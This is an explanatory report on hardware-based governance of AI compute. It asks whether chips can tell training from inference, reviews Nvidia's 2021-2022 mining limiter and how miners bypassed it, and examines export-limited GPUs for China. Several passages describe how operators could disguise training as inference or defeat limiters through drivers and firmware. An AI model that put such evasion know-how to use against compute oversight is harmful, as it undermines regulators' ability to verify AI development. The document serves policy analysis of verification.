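# Can chips reliably tell permitted AI workloads from forbidden ones?

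## What the chip must tell apart and who might try to fool it

AI chips are processors that perform a very large number of multiplications and additions at once. Companies use them to create AI models and to run the finished models for customers. The most familiar kind is the graphics processing unit (GPU), which engineers first designed to draw images and later adapted to the matrix arithmetic of AI. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) describes a current data-centre GPU as combining thousands of parallel compute lanes with fast memory and special circuits for matrix work ("tensor units"). This design does not limit the chip to one use, so the same GPU can train a model in the morning and answer customers' questions in the afternoon.

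Under some proposals for governing AI, a chip, or a device monitoring it, would identify the computing job the chip is running (its workload) so that a regulator could permit some jobs and forbid others. The chip or device would have to distinguish training, which changes a model's weights (the numbers that store what the model has learned), from inference, which runs a model to produce outputs without changing its weights. It would also have to distinguish approved models from all others.

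### Which rules need the distinctions

The simplest case is a rule that caps training but leaves inference unrestricted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted such a treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that argues for a halt to the most advanced AI development. Their draft bans training runs above 10²⁴ floating-point operations (FLOP, single additions or multiplications), bans further training of existing models above 10²³, and requires monitoring of runs above 10²². Running today's models would remain legal. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to be housed in a monitored facility, where the treaty body could restrict how chips operate to separate "permitted inference from prohibited training". *Detecting Hidden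 ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) notes that many other proposals implicitly depend on the ability to distinguish training from inference.

Existing law requires less. The EU's AI Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP pose systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required reports on models above 10²⁶. Both relied on developers' own figures. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found no independent technical check on such reports in the EU, the United States or Britain. The thresholds also impose no duties on inference, a gap Ansari (2026) studies in *Beyond Training*.

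A rule that permits only approved models is hard to enforce by measuring how a workload runs. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) lists refusing to run an unlicensed model among the things a cloud provider might one day do, but judged at the time that no provider could do it without looking at the customer's code or data. This is because two models of the same design perform the same operations in the same order on matrices of the same size, and only the numbers in the matrices differ. Power draw and memory traffic depend mostly on the operations and matrix sizes, so they offer little to separate an approved model from a retrained copy. Proposals for enforcing such rules therefore tend to check the weights themselves, often through attestation, a signed statement from hardware about its identity and the software it has loaded.

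### A training step and an inference request

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A training step begins with a forward pass over a batch of text. The chip takes the list of numbers that represents each token and multiplies it by matrices of weights, layer by layer, until the model predicts the next token. The training program then computes the loss, a measure of how wrong the predictions were. In the backward pass, the chip goes through the layers in reverse and computes the gradient, which is how much the loss would change for a slight change in each weight. The weight update then shifts each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats with the next batch. *ML Inference Scheduling with Predictable Latency* (2025) contrasts training with inference, which consists of the forward pass alone.

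An inference request has two phases. During prefill, the chip processes the user's whole prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results in a cache. During decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, and for every new token it must reread the weights and the growing cache from memory. It does relatively little arithmetic per read, so it spends much of its time waiting for data. *SortedRL* (2026) identifies memory bandwidth as the main constraint on generating text. Prefill, by contrast, involves much the same arithmetic as the forward pass at the start of a training step.

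A common rule of thumb holds that training costs about three times as much computation as a forward pass over the same tokens. It follows from counting matrix products. Take one layer with weights W, input x and output y = Wx. For each token, every weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N weights needs about 2N operations per token in the forward pass. In the backward pass the layer receives ∂L/∂y, the effect of its output on the loss L, and the chip must compute two products from it:

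- ∂L/∂W = (∂L/∂y)xᵀ, the gradient for the layer's own weights;
- ∂L/∂x = Wᵀ(∂L/∂y), which the layer below needs in order to continue.

Each of the two products in the backward pass takes as many operations as the forward one, so the backward pass takes about 4N operations per token. The whole training step takes about 6N, three times the 2N of inference. The weight update adds a few operations per weight, but only once per step, and a step in a large run covers so many tokens that the update adds very little to the total.

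The rule is rough and leaves out attention, the part of the model that compares tokens with one another, which takes more compute as the text gets longer. Developers who save memory by discarding intermediate results must run the forward pass twice, which brings the ratio to about four. If developers freeze the original weights and train only a small addition, they can skip the product for ∂L/∂W for almost all weights, and the ratio drops towards two.

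More importantly, the ratio compares operations per token, and a count of total operations doesn't show how many tokens were processed. With 10²⁴ operations, a company could train a model of 70 billion weights on about 2.4 trillion tokens, or run the same model over about 7.1 trillion. Telling the two jobs apart requires looking at the pattern of the work. Training alternates forward and backward passes, updates all the weights at each step, and exchanges gradients between chips. Heim and colleagues expected large training runs in 2024 to show tens of thousands of chips in fairly constant use, with regular patterns of communication among them and little internet traffic.

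### Where training and inference run together

Those marks suit a long run over a fixed body of text, but much current training works differently. In reinforcement learning, which developers use to teach models to reason, the model writes several attempts at each problem, a checker or a second model scores them, and the training program updates the weights. The updated model then writes the next batch of attempts. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (Gholipour, Assuncao and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier measurements in which generating the attempts took roughly 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of a step's time. In the paper's own tests, the share was 49% and 58%. In one setup in *Accelerating RL Post-Training Rollouts via System-Integrated Speculative Decoding* (2026), a step spent 133.6 seconds generating text and 31.4 seconds training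 on it.

These are shares of time, and they probably overstate the share of operations, since chips are idle more during generation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that reinforcement learning achieves 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, against 15% to 35% for ordinary pre-training. Still, a large part of such a run is inference in the strict sense, done with the same software engines that companies use to serve customers. A chip that only generates attempts changes no weights, but its output goes straight into a training run. The rule's drafters have to decide whether a cap on training should count that chip's operations, and no sensor reading can settle the question. This kind of inference does differ from ordinary serving. Gholipour and colleagues point out that the generating engines receive new weights after every update,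 and that the slowest attempts hold up the whole step.

Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, blurs the boundary because it is small. It typically needs less than 1% of the computing used in the original training, according to Ansari's hardware study, so cluster size, which reveals a frontier run, is little help in detecting it. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) treats fine-tuning as training, whether it is full fine-tuning or low-rank adaptation, in which only a small set of added weights changes. Fine-tuning also doesn't require a backward pass, since Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, fine-tuned language models with billions of weights without one.

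Inference can also substitute for some training. A model that samples many answers, or reasons at greater length, may perform a task that would otherwise have required a larger training run. Ansari illustrates this with a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a single-pass design and perhaps 10²⁴ in a design that uses more compute at inference. Even perfect recognition of training would not help a regulator control capability gained this way. Scher and colleagues accept the point in part. Their treaty concentrates on preventing training, and they say that controls on inference would have to be more invasive.

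There is only partial public data on how developers divide computing between these uses, and the best figures are in dollars. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI spending, estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on computing for research and development in 2025 and $2.7 billion on inference. Two Chinese developers spent a larger share on research and development, according to their stock-exchange filings. MiniMax spent $142 million on it and $38 million on inference in the first three quarters of 2025, and Z.ai spent $183 million and $9 million, respectively, in the first half of that year.

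Research and development includes inference as well as training. Denain and Wu estimate that the final training runs for released models took 9.6% of research and development spending at OpenAI in 2024, 12.3% at Z.ai and 22.6% at MiniMax. The rest went to experiments, unreleased models and the production of synthetic data, which is inference. A monitor at an AI company would therefore encounter both training and inference every day, and much of the training would be experimental, in sizes and forms that keep changing.

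### Recognising, trusting and enforcing

Discussions of "chips that detect training" often conflate three tasks: recognising the workload from measurements, ensuring that the measurements can be trusted, and slowing, stopping or penalising the workload if it is forbidden. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) lists classifying workloads, verifying them, building anti-tamper hardware and enforcing limits on use as separate open problems. Success at one does not guarantee success at the others. For example, an excellent classifier (a program that assigns a workload to a category) is useless if the chip's operator, the party who owns or runs it, can feed it false readings, and a remote off-switch may work flawlessly but be unable to distinguish a training run from a weather forecast.

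Heim and colleagues rated some tasks as much more feasible than others for a cloud provider. They thought it likely feasible to recognise large training and inference jobs, and highly feasible to cut off a customer's account, which providers already do. They thought providers could not verify details of the code or data without direct access.

Each task can be done in the driver (the program through which a computer's other software uses the chip), in firmware (low-level software stored on the device) or in silicon (the circuits).

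| Place | Recognising the workload | Trusting the measurement | Enforcing a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Detailed view of the work sent to the chip | Weak where the operator controls the computer | Easy to add and easy to remove |
| Firmware | Access to the chip's sensors and counters | Depends on the chip rejecting unsigned versions | Can slow or stop the chip |
| Silicon | Direct counts of operations or memory traffic | Strongest, short of physical attack or a design flaw | Can slow or stop the chip, but needs a new chip generation |
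| Outside instrument | Inference from power, heat or network traffic | The verifier can own and seal the instrument | Only by cutting power, network or access |

The verifier in the last row is whoever checks how the operator uses the chips, such as a regulator, a treaty body or a cloud provider. The first three rows describe hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are features in or attached to a chip that help verify or enforce rules on its use. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) notes that some of these could reach existing chips as firmware or driver updates. New circuits take far longer, and Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop them and four more years before enough of the new chips are in use.

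Some proposals would limit what chips can do, so that the chips don't have to recognise the workload. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips by slow cables, which with 2025 algorithms would let them serve models but not train large ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers chips that are good only at inference, but warns that owners could probably use some of today's inference chips for training without much effort, so future designs would have to be deliberately bad at training. Slow cables may also become less effective, because training methods that need little communication between chips are improving. Ansari reports that start-ups have already trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents over ordinary internet connections.

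### Missed runs and false alarms

A classifier can miss a forbidden workload or flag a permitted one. The detection rate is the share of forbidden workloads it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of permitted workloads it flags. A single "accuracy" figure combines both kinds of error and can be badly misleading when forbidden work is rare.

Suppose a provider runs 10,000 jobs in a week and ten of them are forbidden. A classifier with a detection rate of 95% and a false-positive rate of 5% would flag nine or ten forbidden jobs along with about 500 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in fifty would be correct. If the false-positive rate fell to 0.1%, about half of the alarms would be correct. Accuracy would be a misleading measure here, because a program that never flagged anything would score 99.9%. Heim and colleagues had this sort of problem in mind when they warned that even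 a 5% error rate, which laboratory classifiers had reached, might be too high in practice, given the consequences of reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Large training runs last for weeks, which gives a verifier many chances to detect them. If each daily check had an independent one-in-two chance of catching a run, the chance of missing it ten times in a row would be about one in a thousand. This calculation doesn't hold if someone deliberately disguises the run, because a disguise that works one day will usually work the next. The figures that matter for governance are therefore the detection rate for workloads that someone has tried to hide and the cost of hiding them.

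### Three adversaries

An adversary's access to the computing system matters as much as its budget. A cloud customer controls only the code that runs on the chips it rents, while the provider controls the building, power supply, network and billing. Even Anthropic and OpenAI rent most of their computing from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used*. Heim and colleagues judge that customers can hardly falsify billing records. They can reshape a workload to avoid recognition, but this would probably slow it down. If the cloud company is willing to check, the measurements are therefore fairly safe and the main difficulty is recognising the workload, though some of these companies develop AI themselves or have close partners that do.

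A company that owns its chips can also replace drivers and, as Scher and colleagues note of chip owners in general, decline firmware updates. Ansari expects commercial evaders to work mainly through software, by altering weakly protected firmware, exploiting faults in licence checks or restructuring workloads. Well-funded groups outside government could add selective physical attacks. The security features on chips such as the H100 offer only partial protection, because Nvidia designed them for clouds where unrelated customers share machines, not to guard against an owner with unsupervised physical access.

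A state has laboratories that can open a chip, probe it and edit its circuits. Ansari argues that even a state could not plausibly do this to thousands of chips one by one, and that the greater danger is a weakness planted during design or manufacture, which every chip in the production run would carry. States may also control the companies, the data centres and the inspectors' visas. *Beyond Training* rates none of its twenty inference-stage mechanisms as adequate against a state-level actor that runs the models itself and may, for instance, lie about which model is running.

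Nobody can alter a tamper-proof device, while someone can alter a tamper-evident one, but only by leaving traces that an inspector can find later. Ansari argues that tamper evidence is the right standard for governing chips and compares it with the practice of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which has more than 23,000 seals on equipment and material around the world. The argument is persuasive for the measuring device, provided that inspectors visit, check it, and can impose consequences. It does not extend to recognizing workloads, because an operator who disguises training as inference runs ordinary code on an intact chip without breaking a seal.

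"Reliable" therefore means something different in each case. Against a cloud customer, it means a high detection rate on disguised workloads, with few enough false alarms that the provider can investigate every one. Against a company that owns its chips, the readings must also stay accurate even though the company controls the surrounding software, and evasion must cost more than compliance once fines are included. Against a state, the verifier needs instruments that the state cannot secretly alter and that provide evidence of cheating before the forbidden run finishes. Scher and colleagues doubt that present chips can do this. They would station inspectors at the data centres and, where verification still fell short, have the chips switched off.

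## Nvidia's limiter on cryptocurrency mining, 2021 to 2022

In February 2021 Nvidia, the leading designer of GPUs, launched a graphics card with a limiter, a mechanism that slows or stops a chip when it runs a restricted kind of work, in this case mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Nvidia later put the limiter on most of its new gaming cards under the name Lite Hash Rate (LHR), and withdrew it in October 2022. Few other mass-market chips have been designed to detect a forbidden workload when their owners stood to gain by evading detection, and the public record is detailed enough to date each failure.

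### Why Nvidia slowed its own cards

Ethereum is a network of computers that keeps a shared record of transactions in its own currency, ether. Until September 2022, it paid "miners" in new ether for adding to the record. Miners' computers competed to be the first to find a number that, when combined with recent transactions and run through a scrambling function (a hash), gave a result below a set target. They could find one only by trial and error, so a miner's income depended on the number of attempts per second, known as the hash rate.

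GPUs were good at mining cryptocurrency. Smith and Cutress (2021), in *NVIDIA Nerfs Ethereum Hash Rate & Launches CMP Dedicated Mining Hardware*, put the earnings of Nvidia's top gaming card at about $15 a day and described professional miners buying cards by the pallet, sometimes straight from distributors. The consultancy Jon Peddie Research estimated that miners and speculators bought a quarter of the graphics cards shipped in early 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *700,000 GPUs Shipped to Cryptominers in the First Quarter of 2021* (2021). Gamers, already facing a component shortage, found the cards sold out in shops.

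*GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021), Nvidia's launch announcement, said the limiter was meant to get cards to gamers. Nvidia also had a commercial reason. When the previous mining boom collapsed in 2018, miners sold their used cards to gamers, and Nvidia's sales suffered. Along with the limiter, it launched a line of mining-only cards without display outputs, which miners could not later resell to gamers. At the same price, these were a worse buy for miners than gaming cards. The fastest made 86 million attempts a second at 320 watts, while Nvidia's RTX 3080 gaming card made 98 million at 224 watts, so slowing down the gaming cards would make the mining cards easier to sell.

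Nvidia put the limiter only in a new model, the RTX 3060. Smith and Cutress pointed out that Nvidia could not limit cards already sold, because their owners could keep the old drivers.

### What the limiter recognised

Wuebbling wrote that the drivers would detect "specific attributes" of Ethereum's mining algorithm and cut the hash rate by about 50%. Nvidia published little about these attributes, but the algorithm's unusual memory use suggests an answer. For each hash, the chip reads 64 small blocks, 8 kilobytes in all, from scattered places in a data set of several gigabytes. At 45 million hashes a second, which an unrestricted RTX 3060 could reach, the chip reads about 370 gigabytes a second, roughly the most the card's memory can deliver. Few other programs use memory this way for hours. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA To Extend Ethereum Throttle to GeForce RTX 3080*, thought Ethereum "rather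 easy to tell apart" from games and even from other computing work, and had not seen the limiter slow anything else on the RTX 3060. This is one reviewer's experience, not a measured false-positive rate, but players would have noticed quickly if the limiter had often slowed down games.

An early false alarm drew attention to how little the limiter covered. On 10 March 2021, two weeks after the launch, an anonymous Twitter account posted a screenshot of RTX 3060 cards running at about 45 million attempts a second. Within hours, gaming and cryptocurrency sites reported that Chinese miners had cracked the limiter. The Block's *No, Chinese Ethereum miners didn't crack Nvidia's GPU hash rate limiter* (2021) explained that the cards were mining Conflux, a different cryptocurrency to which the limit didn't apply. The account later showed that the cards managed only 25 million attempts a second on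 Ethereum.

Other tests found the same gap. In Tom's Hardware's *GeForce RTX 3070 Ti Crypto Mining*, a later card dropped from about 80 million attempts a second to 40 million as soon as it began mining Ethereum, but mined Conflux and Ravencoin at full speed. Around the launch of the RTX 3060, a tester quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Despite Nvidia's Anti-Mining Lock, RTX 3060 Can Still Earn Up To $7* estimated that a restricted card could make about $6.50 a day mining either of two alternatives to Ethereum. A few weeks later, Smith estimated that the same card would make about $5 a day mining Ethereum without the limit. The two estimates probably rest on different assumptions, and the smaller currencies could not have supported all of Ethereum's miners at those earnings, but an individual miner could switch to them.

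Nvidia later widened the limiter's scope slightly. In June 2021 Guru3D relayed a user's test in which the newer RTX 3080 Ti also slowed down on Ethereum Classic and Ergo, though still not on Conflux or Ravencoin. A limit on all hashing would have been much harder to justify, since ordinary software also computes hashes, for instance to check files for errors. The limiter detected a few algorithms very well, but it could not detect mining in general, which Nvidia wanted to discourage.

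### How long each version held

Nvidia presented the limiter as very hard to remove. Bryan Del Rizzo, a company spokesman, wrote that a "secure handshake" linked the driver, the chip and the card's firmware. The card accepted only software with Nvidia's digital signature, which nobody can produce without the company's private key. Kristy-Leigh Minehan, a mining expert, told The Block on 12 March that only an Nvidia employee could get around the limiter.

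Three days later, on 15 March, Notebookcheck's *The Nvidia GeForce RTX 3060's Etherium mining limit has been bypassed* reported that several news sites had seen the card mine Ethereum at full speed with a driver that Nvidia had just released to developers and testers. Nvidia admitted that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and withdrew it. The signature check had worked correctly, and the cards accepted the driver because it was genuine. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle*, pointed out that the driver also had no expiry date and that Nvidia could not recall the copies. Other checks in the driver still worked, so the limit still applied in some configurations.

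The repair took two months and covered only new cards. From mid-May, Nvidia shipped RTX 3060s that would not work with the faulty driver. Smith (2021), in *NVIDIA Updates GeForce RTX 3060 Ethereum Throttle*, guessed that the company had blown one-way fuses in the chips so that they would run only with newer firmware, which would reject older drivers. The new cards also limited mining more effectively. In tests reported by TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA RTX 3080 Ti, 3060 LHR Tested in Cryptomining Workloads* (2021), one mined Ethereum at about 21 million attempts a second from the start, whereas the original had begun near full speed and then slowed down. Late in May, Nvidia began selling restricted versions of three more models, labelled "Lite Hash Rate" on the box. Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, said that cards already sold would keep their full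 speed.

This version lasted three months. On 15 August 2021, TechPowerUp reported that third-party mining software had raised the rate from 50% of full speed to between 68% and 70%. Miners could not reach full speed until May 2022, when a mining company released new software. According to PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked*, it raised an RTX 3080 Ti from between 85 and 88 million attempts a second to 117 million. Two models with a third version of the limiter stayed restricted a little longer. Later in 2022, Tom's Hardware reported that the same company had got them to 90% of full speed.

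Hackers also targeted Nvidia's secrets. Earlier that year, a group called Lapsus$ had threatened to publish a way around the limiter unless Nvidia met its demands, though PC Gamer found no sign that the group ever published one.

Ethereum stopped using mining on 15 September 2022, in a change known as the Merge. The network has since chosen who adds to its record based on how much currency they have deposited, so a fast GPU gives no advantage. About a month after the Merge, Nvidia released a driver without the limiter. PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) reports a test of the driver on Ethereum Classic, which still used mining, in which the rate rose from 75 million attempts a second to over 103 million.

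| Stage | Period | Length | Ethereum speed within a miner's reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original RTX 3060 | 25 February to 15 March 2021 | 18 days | About 50% |
| After Nvidia's mistake | 15 March to mid-May 2021 | 2 months | Up to 100% on the RTX 3060, in some configurations |
| Revised and LHR cards | Mid-May to 15 August 2021 | 3 months | About 50% |
| After partial recovery | 15 August 2021 to May 2022 | 9 months | About 70% |
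| After full recovery | May to 15 September 2022 | 4 months | 100% on most models |
| After the Merge | 15 September to October 2022 | 1 month | No Ethereum left to mine |

The limiter therefore worked at its intended strength for about 110 of the 567 days between its launch and the Merge, or about a fifth of the time. At the outset, Smith and Cutress had compared it to copy protection built into a driver and warned of "a very real chance" that it wouldn't work for long.

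### Whether it got cards to gamers

A limiter that fails technically can still serve its purpose if it deters enough buyers for long enough. Nvidia applied its limiter widely. The company said that over 80% of the current-generation gaming cards it shipped in the quarter ending around the start of August 2021 had the limiter, according to GfxSpeak's *Nvidia's Q2 FY22 results*.

The best evidence that the limiter deterred miners comes from eBay resale prices that TechSpot (2021) collected in August 2021. Restricted RTX 3060 Ti cards sold for about $850, and unrestricted ones for at least $1,250. The two were identical for gaming, so only people who wanted to mine had reason to pay the extra $400. Gamers who bought the restricted version paid less, but still more than twice the $400 list price.

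The same prices also show how much the partial recovery had weakened Nvidia's limiter. *GPU Prices and Cryptocurrency Returns* (Wilson, 2022) uses a simple model in which miners bid for whichever card gives the most hash rate per dollar. Cards that miners buy should therefore all cost about the same per unit of hash rate, and cards they avoid should cost more. Using Wilson's figure of 60 million attempts a second, an unrestricted RTX 3060 Ti cost about $21 for each million attempts a second. The restricted card cost about $20 at the recovered 70% of full speed, and would have cost $28 if the limit had still held at 50%. By mid-August, then, miners had little reason to prefer either card, and gamers were probably bidding against them for both.

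Wilson also found that between June and September 2021, a 1% rise in the price of ether was associated with a 0.22% rise in the resale price of the RTX 3080 and a 0.19% rise for the RTX 3060 Ti. This is weaker evidence about the limiter than it seems, because the study used only Nvidia's own-brand "Founders Edition" cards, and TechSpot lists the Founders Edition RTX 3060 Ti among the unrestricted models. The result does show that miners were still driving up the price of cards they could use freely.

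AMD, Nvidia's main rival, put no limiter on its cards, so its prices offer a rough comparison. According to German price data in TechPowerUp's *NVIDIA & AMD GPU Prices Up 7% Since August in Germany* (2021), Nvidia's cards fell from 304% of list price at their spring peak to 150% in the summer, while AMD's fell from 214% to 153%. Nvidia's steeper fall coincided with the arrival of the LHR cards, but also with a drop in the price of ether, and Nvidia's prices had further to fall because miners had bid them up more. In the autumn, both brands' prices rose by similar amounts, to 170% for Nvidia and 174% for AMD, although most new Nvidia cards now had the limiter. If the limiter had shielded gamers from mining demand, Nvidia's prices should have risen clearly less than AMD's.

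The shortage eased in 2022, but the limiter had little to do with it. Fortune (2022) reported in June that collapsing cryptocurrency values had made mining less profitable, so miners might be selling off their cards. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that spring that the company had "limited visibility" into how much mining affected demand for its GPUs (GfxSpeak, *Nvidia Q1 FY23 results*). On this evidence, the limiter made some cards cheaper for gamers than they would otherwise have been, mostly in the summer of 2021, but did not end the shortage. It could not have done much more, because it added no cards to the supply and miners could still buy AMD's.

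### From mining cards to AI chips

Much of this history would apply to AI chips. A few dollars a day per card, across hundreds of thousands of cards, was enough to keep software developers working to bypass the limiter for over a year. An AI company that wanted to run a forbidden workload would have far more at stake. Nvidia built the limiter to protect its own market and dropped it once that market no longer needed protecting. A limit on AI training would reduce the vendor's sales, so a regulator would have to require the vendor to maintain it.

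Owners' possession of the cards mattered more than the strength of the limiter. They could keep a faulty driver for as long as they liked, and the repair reached only cards that Nvidia had not yet made. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, lists protection against reverting to older firmware among the features that a licensing scheme for AI chips would need, and says that Nvidia's H100 appears to have it. That would help with a flaw like the one in March 2021, but only if the owner had already installed the corrected version. Petrie also argues that physical attacks on AI chips might need expensive equipment and be hard to repeat across thousands of chips. The attacks on the mining limiter, however, used software, and one copy worked on every card of the same type. Digital signatures also don't protect against a vendor's own mistakes, because they prove who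 issued a driver, not whether it does what the regulator wanted.

In one respect Nvidia had a much easier task than an AI regulator would, because every Ethereum miner had to run exactly the same algorithm or the network would reject the result. Miners could rewrite the code around the algorithm, but they couldn't change the calculation or the scattered memory reads that made it recognizable. AI developers can change a model's design, the batch size, the numerical precision and how the work is spread over chips, and still end up with a trained model. Training also shares most of its arithmetic with inference, which the regulator would want to permit, whereas mining had little in common with games. Proposals for AI chips therefore look at broader signs of use. O'Gara and colleagues discuss metering energy, arithmetic operations and memory traffic together, partly so that regulators can adapt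 if the inputs to AI development change. Broader measures would be harder to evade by switching algorithms, as miners did with Conflux, but they would also catch more permitted work.

An AI regulator would have advantages that Nvidia lacked. Nvidia sold gaming cards through shops to anonymous buyers, and a miner could profit from a single card at home, whereas a frontier training run needs thousands of chips working together in a data centre. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) reports that proposals for international AI agreements include inspections of chip factories, tracking of production and registries of chip locations. None of these measures applied to mining cards. Miners also faced no fines for getting around the limit, and companies could openly advertise that they helped them do it.

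Nvidia learned of each failure almost at once because miners published their hash rates and journalists repeated the tests. But an AI company or state that defeated a limit on training would have good reason to keep quiet, so the limit might appear to work long after it had failed.

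## Graphics and AI chips weakened for export to China

In January 2025, a little over two years after dropping the mining limiter, Nvidia again launched a gaming card with part of its performance held back, this time because of American export law. The RTX 5090D is a version of its flagship RTX 5090 for buyers in China, where US rules forbid the sale of the fastest AI chips without a licence. According to TechNode's *NVIDIA launches China-customized RTX 5090D with 29% reduction in AI performance* (2025), the two cards have the same 21,760 processing cores, clock speeds and 32 gigabytes of memory. They are also equally fast at ray tracing, a way of calculating realistic light in games. Only the rated AI performance differs, falling 29% from 3,352 trillion operations a second to 2,375.

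Cutting a chip's capacity is simpler than using a mining limiter. If a chip is slow enough at AI, nobody has to detect AI workloads, and the owner gains nothing by disguising them. Nvidia has made several such chips for China since 2022, for data centres and gamers, and Chinese developers have trained well-known models on some of them.

### How the United States measures a chip

The export rules rank chips by total processing performance (TPP). Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, give the formula:

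TPP = 2 × MAC_TOPS × b

MAC_TOPS is the peak number of multiply-accumulate operations the chip can do, in trillions per second, and b is the length in bits of the numbers it works on. The formula includes a factor of 2 because a multiply-accumulate is one multiplication and one addition. Chips handle short numbers faster than long ones, often twice as fast at half the length, and multiplying by b offsets this difference. Where a chip supports several lengths, the highest result counts.

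The RTX 5090's advertised figure can't go straight into the formula. Nvidia's architecture paper for the card shows that the 3,352 trillion operations are on 4-bit numbers and assume "sparsity", a shortcut that lets the chip skip half of the numbers when they are zero. The export rules don't count this shortcut, which leaves 1,676 trillion operations, or 838 trillion multiply-accumulates. The card's TPP is therefore 2 × 838 × 4 = 6,704, above the limit of 4,800, and its peak rates for 8-bit and 16-bit numbers give the same result. The RTX 5090D's advertised figure is 2,375, so its TPP is half of that times 4 bits, or 4,750. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance* reported the same figure, which is 50 points below the limit. Nvidia evidently chose the size of the cut to fit the limit.

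The rules also use performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. This stops sellers from getting around the limit with many small, fast chips. The RTX 5090D has a density of about 6.3, and a data-centre chip of the same speed would need a licence at 5.92 or above. The card avoids this requirement because this part of the rules covers only chips designed or marketed for data centres. *Chip Architectures Under Advanced Computing Sanctions* (Ning and Wentzlaff, 2025) calls such rules "marketing-based" and argues that policymakers could instead specify gaming chips whose design makes them poor at AI. That may be getting harder, because games now use AI too. Nvidia's paper describes an RTX 5090 feature that trains tiny neural networks during play to estimate how light bounces around a scene.

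### The reported three-second lock

Nvidia has not explained how it limits the RTX 5090D's AI performance. Before the launch, HWCooling's *GeForce RTX 5090 gets Chinese D version, no performance reduction* relayed a claim that the company had disabled none of the matrix circuits and would apply the limit in software. Two later articles both relied on one post by an anonymous user of the Chinese forum Chiphell. Tom's Hardware's *China-tailored RTX 5090D has AI and cryptomining limiters* summarised the post as saying that the card would lock itself after three seconds when the driver detected AI inference or mining, and that it could not be overclocked or used alongside other GPUs. HotHardware's *NVIDIA GeForce RTX 5090D For China Spotted With Crypto And AI Locks* used a machine translation of the post and interpreted the lock as a power limit.

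If the leak is right, Nvidia has put a workload classifier into a card on general sale. The card would have to slow down AI software without slowing the AI inside games. The leak is also hard to understand because it described "generative AI" as exempt, and generative AI runs by inference.

Published specifications confirm only the lower rating. Asus, which makes a version of the card, lists it at 2,375 trillion operations and includes an overclocking mode that adds barely 1% to the clock speed. Tom's Hardware's *RTX 5090D overclocked to 3.4 GHz consumes 1,000W* describes how an Asus manager overclocked the card much further with a modified board and liquid nitrogen. The claim about overclocking was therefore too broad. In the same article's three graphics tests, an unmodified RTX 5090D scored slightly higher than an RTX 5090. PassMark's *GeForce RTX 5090 vs GeForce RTX 5090 D*, which pools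 results from users, also puts the Chinese card about 8% ahead in general computing, so whatever Nvidia did does not slow all non-gaming work.

None of those tests involved AI, and no public test confirms the lock or rules it out. The most relevant AI tests come from the Chinese site Expreview, which ran language models on the RTX 5090D and its successor. Khan reports in *China-Exclusive RTX 5090 D V2 Benchmarks Reveal 2% Slower Gaming Performance* that the successor, which has less memory, was up to 10% slower. Khan mentions no lock, and a card that had throttled itself severely after three seconds would probably not have shown a difference due to memory. But the comparison left out the uncut RTX 5090, so it can't show how much AI performance the RTX 5090D lost or whether the card had a milder limit.

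### A second version with less memory

Nvidia replaced the card with the RTX 5090D V2 in August 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia RTX 5090D V2 limits AI performance even more* compares the specifications, and the table adds the TPP.

| | RTX 5090 | RTX 5090D | RTX 5090D V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | January 2025 | January 2025 | August 2025 |
| Processing cores | 21,760 | 21,760 | 21,760 |
| Rated AI operations per second | 3,352 trillion | 2,375 trillion | 2,375 trillion |
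| TPP | 6,704 | 4,750 | 4,750 |
| Memory | 32 GB | 32 GB | 24 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,792 GB/s | 1,792 GB/s | 1,344 GB/s |
| List price | $1,999 | $2,299 | $2,299 |

The new card has four fewer memory chips, and their places on the board are empty. This doesn't change its TPP, but it slows text generation, which depends mainly on memory bandwidth. The earlier cut in arithmetic performance mattered more for training and for processing long prompts.

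Expreview's tests show that a cut of this kind is imprecise, because it slowed some work unrelated to AI more than it slowed language models. Games ran only 1% to 2% slower than on the first version, but the 3D program Blender, which artists use to render images and film, ran 10% to 19% slower. Performance fell about 20% in a test of another rendering program.

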